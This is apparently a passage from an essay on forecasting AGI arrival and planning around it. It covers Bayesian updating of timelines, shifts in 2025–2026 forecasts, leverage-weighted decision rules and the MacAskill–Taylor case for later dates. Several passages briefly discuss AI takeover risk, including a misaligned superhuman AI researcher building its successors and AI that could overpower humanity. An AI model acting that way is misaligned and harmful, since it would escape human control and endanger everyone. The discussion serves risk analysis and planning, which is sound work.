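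Suppose the eight-hour result had a 40% chance of happening in 2025 under a fast model and a 2% chance under a slow one, and it didn't happen. If the two models started with equal weights, the fast model's weight falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.98), or 38%. Now suppose that in 2026 AI speeds up AI research by an amount that had a 20% chance under the fast model and a 4% chance under the slow one. The fast model's weight rises to (38 × 20)/(38 × 20 + 62 × 4), or 75%. Anyone who had discarded the fast model after 2025 would have set its weight to zero, and this calculation couldn't have raised it again.

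### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Real forecasts have moved in both directions. The table follows four medians over about a year.

| Forecast | Late 2025 | April to June 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | October 2027 | June 2028 | September 2027 |
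| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | June 2033 | February 2033 | November 2030 |

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025, when it published a new model. By April 2026 its members had reversed part of that change, mainly because the task lengths METR measured had kept growing quickly. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability from three years to one. In November the group moved its dates earlier again after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027.

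The forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) moved from May 2027 in July 2025 to June 2028 a year later. The passage of time may explain this shift better than growing doubt about AI. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median moved eight months later, so it stayed about two years away. A constant hazard rate produces the same pattern. If the chance of arrival is 29% a year, the median is always about two years away, because the chance of no arrival in two years is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%.

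By late October 2026 the Metaculus median was back to September 2027, but forecasters still gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may have thought that a qualifying system already existed and that the question would be settled with an earlier date. Others may not have updated old forecasts. If no such system existed, the onlooker should delete at least that 25%. The new median is then the date at which the old cumulative probability reached 62.5%, which is the deleted 25% plus half of the remaining 75%. That date is halfway between the old median and the upper quartile of November 2029, or about October 2028, if the probability is spread evenly between them. With this correction, the apparent move to earlier dates disappears.

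The "first general AI system" question is better evidence that the crowd's views changed. Its median date moved earlier by more than two years between June and October, and its lower-quartile date of March 2028 was still in the future.

### Why a coherent forecaster can't expect to revise in a known direction

If a forecaster expects to raise her probability next month, she should raise it now. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. The illustrative forecast passes this test. There is a 25% chance that AGI arrives in 2027–2029, in which case the risk is 20%, and a 75% chance that it doesn't, in which case the risk becomes 9.67%. The average is 25% × 20% + 75% × 9.67%, or 12.25%, which was her initial estimate.

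Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, but thinks a forthcoming report is 80% likely to raise her estimate to 50% and 20% likely to lower it to 30%. The probability-weighted average of those two estimates is 46%, so her estimate should already be 46%.

A forecaster may still think her estimate is more likely to rise than fall, as long as the possible fall is larger. If her estimate is 40%, an 80% chance of moving to 45% and a 20% chance of moving to 20% average out to 40%. Before 2030, the forecaster in the illustrative example can likewise be 75% confident that her total will fall, because the possible rise to 20% balances the smaller but more likely fall.

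The rule applies to probabilities, not medians. Forecasters can predict that a median will usually move later as long as AGI hasn't arrived. They can't be as sure that their uncertainty will shrink. A reader asked the AI Futures Project how much a year of data should narrow its forecast for automated coding. The project replied that the forecast should narrow on average but could easily widen, because evidence of slow progress would spread the probability over more years in the long right tail.

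A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters have been reacting too little to news. In a graph Ord reproduces, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. A crowd that took full account of each piece of news would have been unlikely to move the same way for so long, though a few large surprises could have caused the change.

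Too much movement is also a warning sign. Unpredictable revisions don't systematically reinforce or offset each other, so the sum of their squares, from today until the answer is known, should average p(1 − p) for a forecast that starts at probability p. For a forecast that starts at 40%, this is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each 20-point swing adds 0.2² = 0.04, so six of them add up to 0.24. A forecaster who has made six such swings back and forth, and is no closer to knowing the answer, has probably been overreacting to news.

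### How quickly to follow new evidence

The record of the past 18 months favours quick updating. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with results. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel had expected even lower scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

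Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast a number halfway between the two, as many forecasters probably did. This was reasonable at the time, but he should have shifted weight towards the faster trend as results kept matching it. His forecasts improved once he did so at the end of 2025.

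A single acceleration in AI could explain all these misses, so they don't count as separate failures. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which suggests that benchmark scores can rise much faster than AI changes the economy.

The reaction in November 2026 to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed shows that a revision can come too late and still go too far. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, and that people who made major revisions after METR's study had probably been wrong beforehand. Anyone who expected METR to confirm the company's claims should have revised their forecast before it did. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence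 in 2027 as the normal expectation. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year slightly below 50%.

There are good reasons to discount the study somewhat. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. Cotra, who now works at METR, wants far more and better evidence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark and uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to show that AI does much worse on real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

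Naam's data doesn't refute METR, because he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures. It is still directly relevant to milestones such as replacing human researchers, whose work is mostly untidy. However, four months is a short time, and the results also depend on which tasks employees choose to give to AI.

Forecasters can also err by fitting only the newest observation. Lifland and colleagues ran their model many times and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, the figure they inferred from METR's estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because such runs usually have slower growth. Discarding the runs that don't match works like renormalising, but it can't show whether the model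 itself is wrong. Because so few runs matched the November figure, the group also looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusions.

A standing discount for unknown errors does not always help either. The model Lifland was using gave December 2028 for superhuman coding, but he had earlier forecast 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August the AI Futures Project reported that he thought 2030 looked more accurate and was applying a smaller discount. Three months later he expected an even stronger milestone in 2027.

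A better approach is to make the discount depend on how far one trusts the new evidence. Suppose a forecaster gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 20% chance before METR's study. She would give 60% if she knew the estimate was right, and would go back to 20% if she learned it was worthless. If she thinks it 60% likely to be right, she should now say

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%.

Until Anthropic releases the missing evidence, a figure between 20% and 60% reflects both what she already knows and her doubts. When the evidence comes out, she will move up to 60% or down to 20%, but she can't tell in advance which.

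### When new dates call for a new risk curve

A forecaster who revises her AGI arrival dates should redraw the risk curve only if the reason for the revision also changes how dangerous AGI would be when it arrives.

Suppose the risk today is 20%, safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, and AGI is six years away. The risk at arrival is 20% × 0.95⁶, or 14.7%. If AI doubles the speed of AI research and AGI arrives in three years instead, the risk at arrival is 20% × 0.95³, or 17.1%. But AI might also double the speed of safety research. Three years would then bring six years' worth of safety progress, and the risk would again be 14.7%.

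Faster AI research could also shorten the period between AGI and superintelligence, when researchers could learn from the real system. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's model, they removed 30% of the remaining risk in the first three months and then 20% of the rest over the following year. With that period, the risk is 14.7% × 0.7 × 0.8 = 8.2% if AGI takes six years and 9.6% if it takes three. If AI improves itself so fast that the period disappears, the risk for AGI in three years is 17.1%. The earlier date adds 1.4 percentage points, and losing that period adds another 7.5.

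It matters whether AI is causing the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such a researcher, which would add another developer and more pressure to hurry. Cotra, quoted by Mother Jones, expects that AI produced by such a feedback loop could very easily overpower humanity.

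Dates and takeoff speed don't always move together. In August the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly, but takeoff in its model became somewhat slower because the model now included the training needed to put software improvements to use. On Metaculus, the expected gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence fell from 33 months to 28 in the year to October 2026, while the forecast date of the first general AI system moved about two and a half years earlier. Judging by those medians, the crowd changed its mind much more about when AGI would arrive than about how fast AI would advance afterwards.

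In the illustrative forecast, suppose news about AI-driven research moves ten percentage points from 2030–2034 to 2027–2029. With the old curve, the total rises from 12.25% to 12.75%. If the forecaster also concludes that a faster takeoff raises the conditional risk from 20% to 25% in 2027–2029 and from 15% to 18% in 2030–2034, her total becomes

35% × 25% + 20% × 18% + 2.75 points = 15.1%.

The new dates account for only 0.5 of the 2.85-point increase.

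If 2030 then begins without AGI, she deletes the 35% and divides the other contributions by 0.65. Keeping the higher curve gives (3.6 + 2.75)/0.65, or 9.8%. But if she concludes that AGI failed to arrive because AI never sped up research as much as she feared, she should also return the 2030–2034 risk to 15%, which gives (3 + 2.75)/0.65, or 8.8%.

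## Weighting timelines for decisions rather than for probability

A planner choosing which arrival dates to prepare for needs to consider her leverage as well as the probabilities. Ines thought arrival by 2035 was only 40% likely, but it received two thirds of her total decision weight because she multiplied each probability by her leverage.

Only the ratios between leverages matter. If Ines had used 6 and 2 instead of 3 and 1, she would still have got two thirds. She makes the weights add up to 100% so that she can read them as a rough division of effort.

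### The "Timelines to what?" proposal

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post in a newsletter from the funder Coefficient Giving, applies this idea to AI careers. It focuses on when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, rather than when AI will reach some ability. Some of those decisions come years before AGI and others long after it. The post multiplies each period's share of "decision importance" by a guess at leverage to produce a DIAL ("Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage") distribution.

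The importance shares are rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. The multipliers are the post's own.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |
| Sum | 100% | | 103.3 | 100% |

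The 44% includes a guess about how useful people's work is, so it is not a forecast that AGI will arrive before 2029. The post's author mostly defers to Greenblatt on dates, and takes his view to be roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. If such an early arrival carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, it would add 25% × 20%, or 5 percentage points, to the total risk. Using the 44% instead would give 8.8 points, but the extra 3.8 would come from the guess about usefulness, which doesn't make a catastrophe any more likely. The 15% would be wrong too, because it measures how much the decisions of those years matter.

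The weight can also change when the timeline forecast does not. If thousands of people joined the safety field tomorrow and the multiplier for the years before 2029 fell from 3 to 2, the weight on those years would fall to 30/88.3, or 34%.

The post tests its method on a student deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036 and have no effect after that. If she plans around a single date, the end of 2033, the choice is a tie, since seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. The importance shares favour the degree:

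- Without the degree: 15 + 25 + 20 = 60.
- With the degree: 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

Adding the leverage multipliers reverses this. Going straight to work then scores 90 (45 + 25 + 20), while the degree still scores 63. The years after 2036 count equally either way, so they cancel out. The degree would have to double her effectiveness to be worth the time.

The reversal doesn't need a multiplier as large as 3. With a multiplier of m for the years before 2029, going straight to work scores 15m + 45, which exceeds 63 when m is above 1.2. This margin for error matters because the author thinks the multipliers may be "totally wrong". They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. But the reversal still requires early work to have somewhat more leverage than later work.

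The two columns of inputs also don't match, because the importance shares depend on the date of a decision, while the multipliers depend on whether AI arrives early or late. A law passed in 2028 belongs in the first row by date, but it might matter most if AGI arrives in 2040. Part of the argument for tripling the first row is that other people won't have time to help, but in this case they would have twelve years to improve the law.

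### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

In the Forum discussion of Ord's essay for Forethought, Greenblatt gave several reasons to give early AGI extra weight in decisions. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work matters more. They can also target their work better, because less will have changed since they planned it. He thinks early arrival is riskier, and that riskier futures usually offer more leverage. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AGI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if it comes early.

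Delaney makes a similar point about switching in *What timelines to act on*. Someone who prepares for early arrival and is wrong has time to make a new plan, but someone who wrongly prepares for late arrival doesn't. He adds that some long-term work, such as building a community, takes years and can't be rushed at the end.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) puts the argument from neglect in mathematical form. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra unit of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the deadline. If AI safety gets 1,000 researcher-years before an early arrival and 10,000 before a late one, an extra year of research raises the chance of success ten times as much in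 the early case.

Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving "later", 20 to 70 years away. His first model is

value of soon work / value of later work = (p_S/p_L) × (n_S/n_L) × (r_L/r_S).

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to the problem when it comes, and r is the total work the problem will receive. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians gave

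0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

They thought later arrival more than four times as likely, yet extra work on early arrival came out about three times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so effort on each problem grows exponentially. A 1% boost today is still a 1% boost at the deadline, whenever that comes. This favors the problem that has had less work so far, because boosting it by 1% takes less work. The median estimate was that later arrival had received three times as much work as early arrival, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on later arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

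The estimates behind the medians vary widely. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every input and 153 with the highest. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. He counts arrival by 2035 as "soon", and many forecasters now think AGI is at least as likely to arrive by then as later. At even odds, with the other medians unchanged, the second model would also favour early arrival, by 3 to 1. But those medians are out of date too, since the safety field is now much larger and 2035 is only nine years away.

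### When higher risk means more leverage

Greenblatt's claim that riskier futures offer more leverage holds only up to a point, as two items on Delaney's list show. One, which he calls "firefighting", applies to people who think the overall risk is low. They probably expect most catastrophes to come from unusually early AGI, so they should work on those scenarios. In the illustrative forecast, AGI has only a 32.5% chance of arriving before April 2031, three years before the median arrival date, but those early arrivals account for half of the 12.25 points of risk.

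"Playing to your outs", a phrase from card games, applies to people who think the risk is very high. If AI's early arrival almost guarantees disaster, they might do more good by preparing for a late arrival, which would still give them a chance of success.

Suppose a project improves the odds of a good outcome by a small fixed percentage, whatever those odds are. The probability of catastrophe then falls by an amount proportional to R(1 − R), where R is the risk without the project. The reduction is largest when R is 50% and small when R is close to 0% or 100%.

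| | Early arrival | Late arrival | Where the project does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's risk | 20% | 5% | |
| R(1 − R) | 0.16 | 0.0475 | Early, by 3.4 times |
| Pessimist's risk | 95% | 70% | |
| R(1 − R) | 0.0475 | 0.21 | Late, by 4.4 times |

Both people think early arrival is more dangerous, but only the optimist should put extra weight on it for that reason.

### Hedging, and the year with a 10% chance

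In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. He compares a minister who plans only for the date she prefers to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

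*AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 Forum post, goes further. It proposes that forecasters headline the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the median, and that everyone treat that year as the deadline for solving alignment. A 10% chance within ten years would already be "crunch time". (*AI Risk timelines*, which put the 10% year in 2026, is an updated version.)

Planning for the median can leave the risk from earlier arrivals unaddressed. The illustrative forecast reaches 10% in early 2028 and 50% in early 2034. Suppose a safeguard would halve the conditional risk if it were ready when AGI arrived. Arrivals from 2028 to the end of 2033 contribute 6.9 points of risk (3.33 + 3.6), so having the safeguard ready at the start of 2028 instead of 2034 would prevent about 3.5 points.

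Still, no percentile can serve as a deadline for every project. Having the safeguard in place during 2028 is worth 8.3% × 20% × ½, or 0.83 percentage points, while having it in place during 2040 is worth 0.07 percentage points. Whether to hurry depends on whether those benefits outweigh the downsides of hurrying, which differ between a cheap monitoring tool and an international treaty. The 10% year also doesn't show how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived then, so the 2022 post also has forecasters estimate the probability of doom given AGI in that year.

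A commenter objected that the post's main evidence, a forecast of more than a 10% chance within 14 years, didn't support its claim of a 10% chance within ten. The post's author replied that the ten-year chance might be 6 or 7%, and that the difference would hardly change what he did. If so, the argument depends more on the size of the stakes than on the 10% threshold.

A 10% year also leaves out most of the forecast. According to a reader of Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence reaches 10% in 2027 and 90% in 2195, while Lifland's reaches 10% in 2028 and 90% in 2165. A planner who heard only the 10% years might give up every project that takes longer than a year or two, even though AGI will probably arrive after the 10% year.

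Ord uses the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. The book compares less well if quicker work has extra leverage when AI arrives soon. Suppose a quick project does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does otherwise. Its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. To match it, the book must do 1.4/0.8, or 1.75, times as much good as the quick project if AI arrives later. Without the extra leverage, it would need to do only 1.25 times as much.

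Many long projects could meet that standard. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he accepts that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected. But a five-year project that loses even half its expected value can still be much better than the alternative if it would otherwise do ten times as much good.

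Ord also suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival. He sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, though he admits that he doesn't know everything the field is doing. A reader disagreed, arguing that much research on problems other than alignment assumes long timelines and never explains how it would help if AGI came soon. The Multiplier post leaves open whether the field's current division of effort is far from the 44, 24, 19 and 13% in the table. Delaney suggests measuring that division, and until someone does, there is little evidence for either Ord's suspicion or the reader's objection.

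### The case for later dates

Forethought's note of January 2026, by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, disputes the claim that early arrival offers more leverage. It accepts that early arrival is more neglected and probably riskier, but adds that people would have more money, researchers and understanding to work with if AGI came later. It also asks how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. The value of preventing one is

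reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

To estimate the second factor, MacAskill and Taylor assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. They each guessed the chances of avoiding four problems that would rule out such a future, given that companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each guess, they assumed that humanity had avoided a takeover and all the problems in the rows above.

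| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of the world by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values holding power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between different values | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
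| Product | 0.21, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.042 |

Taylor's first entry, 76%, shows how they reasoned. If AI research is automated by 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a lead large enough to dominate every other country and, if it gets that lead, a 22% risk that a tiny group seizes control. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead and a 50% risk of a seizure if it gets one. The combined risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%, which leaves 76%. By 2035 she expects coups in the United States to be less likely, because takeoff would be slower and institutions better prepared, but by 2045 she expects a greater chance of Chinese dominance to outweigh that improvement.

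Dividing the products for 2035 by those for 2027 gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. The note therefore estimates that averting a takeover is worth about 30–50% more under 2035 timelines than under 2027 ones. It also estimates that averting one is worth 55–90% more under 2035 timelines than under 2045 ones. The 90% relies on a product of 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 guesses, but those guesses multiply to 0.16, which lowers her figure to about 75%.

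The 30–50% figure is very uncertain. Most of it comes from the last two rows, where Taylor's figures are again guesses. MacAskill's figures for the third row depend partly on how narrowly one defines good values, and he is particularly unsure about the fourth. Both authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. Their main point is that the calculation should include the value of the future.

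If a planner does accept the estimate, it gives her a break-even point. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point under 2035 timelines would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points under 2027 timelines to do the same amount of good. Suppose she could cut it by 2 points under the earlier date, to which she gives a 20% chance, and by 1 point under the later one, to which she gives 30%. If the future is worth 1.4 times as much under the later date, her decision weights are

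- 2027: 20% × 2 × 1 = 0.40.
- 2035: 30% × 1 × 1.4 = 0.42.

She should be almost indifferent, although her work would reduce takeover risk twice as much if AGI came early.

### Different work suits different dates

MacAskill and Taylor think the date to plan for depends on the person. They think experienced researchers and policy-makers who can start at once should focus on shorter timelines, because the extra risk reduction these people could achieve if AI arrives early could well exceed the break-even point.

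Funders should plan for AGI arriving closer to 2035. If it comes in 2027, the safety field will be short of skilled people rather than money, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in time. By 2035, new organisations would have had time to grow. A slower takeoff might also let funders pay for large numbers of human-level AIs to do research, which could be added far more quickly than human researchers could be hired.

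When a funder spends money is a separate choice from which AGI arrival date she prepares for. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that we should probably be spending more now, which is compatible with preparing for a later arrival. For example, a grant made today to train researchers who will be senior in 2035 does both.

Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as making coups harder, focus on timelines of ten years or more. Their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which is more likely if advanced AI arrives later. This advantage may be small. If the risk of takeover is 20% with early arrival and 5% with late arrival, the chance that the work matters rises from 80% to 95%, a factor of 1.19. Forethought also points out that the safety field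 now has close ties to the leading AI companies and will probably have less influence if governments or Chinese developers take the lead. Losing a fifth of that influence would be enough to cancel the advantage.

Delaney also thinks people in different positions should focus on different timelines, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Those already inside AI companies and key government offices should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence later. Some advocates may also judge that the current American administration won't listen to them, and prefer to plan for its successors. Overall, he leans slightly towards planning for early arrival and suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's forecast. In the illustrative forecast, that is late 2030, close to the date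 by which half of the risk has arrived.

Although a single percentile is a convenient summary for a whole field, it is a poor guide for an individual. In the July interview, Ord argues that somebody should prepare for each plausible period, but that nobody has to prepare for all of them.

### How leverage can count the same risk twice

The risk curve already includes the higher risk if AI arrives early. If a planner also includes that risk in her leverage multiplier and then combines the multiplier with the curve, she counts it twice.

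Suppose she compares two periods of the illustrative forecast. Because early arrival is more neglected, her project would remove 3% of the risk from AGI that arrives in 2027–2029 but only 2% of the risk from AGI that arrives in 2035–2049.

| | 2027–2029 | 2035–2049 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Conditional risk | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Fraction of the risk removed | 3% | 2% | 1.5 |
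| Reduction in total risk | 0.15 points | 0.04 points | 3.75 |

If AGI arrives in the earlier period, her project lowers the risk by 20% × 3%, or 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 percentage points in the later one. She could reasonably say that early arrival gives her three times the leverage, which is a factor of 2 for higher risk multiplied by a factor of 1.5 for neglect.

Suppose she forgets where the 3 came from. She sees that the two periods contribute 5 points and 2 points to the total risk, and she triples the first. Her weights are then 15 and 2, a ratio of 7.5. This is twice the correct ratio of 3.75, because the 5 points already included the higher conditional risk.

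She can avoid the mistake by checking the units of her leverage. If it measures percentage points of risk removed, as the 3 does, she should multiply it by the probability of arrival. If it measures the fraction of the risk removed, as the 1.5 does, she should multiply it by the contribution to total risk. Both methods give 3.75.

The same problem may affect the 44% in the DIAL table. When Greenblatt gave 15% of decision importance to the years before 2029, he may already have allowed for how dangerous an early arrival would be. The post justifies its multiplier of 3 only by neglect and easier targeting, which would avoid counting that danger twice. But the multiplier comes from a survey whose respondents may also have considered danger. If a factor of 1.5 in the multiplier reflected danger that the 15% already included, the multiplier should be 2 and the weight 34%.

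Neglect can also be counted twice. A planner might triple the weight on early arrival because few people are working on it, then raise the weight again because few projects address it. But one fact can legitimately affect two rows of the table, as long as each effect appears only once. For example, a shortage of safety work can make early AGI more dangerous and also make the next project more effective.

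Forethought's estimate of the value of the future needs the same care. Taylor gives a 24% chance that fewer than 20 people seize control under 2027 timelines, and such a seizure would count as an existential catastrophe on many definitions. If a planner's risk curve already includes it, and her leverage measures how much of that combined risk she can remove, she should leave out the first row of MacAskill and Taylor's table. The advantage of 2035 over 2027 then falls to 24% on Taylor's figures and 45% on MacAskill's.
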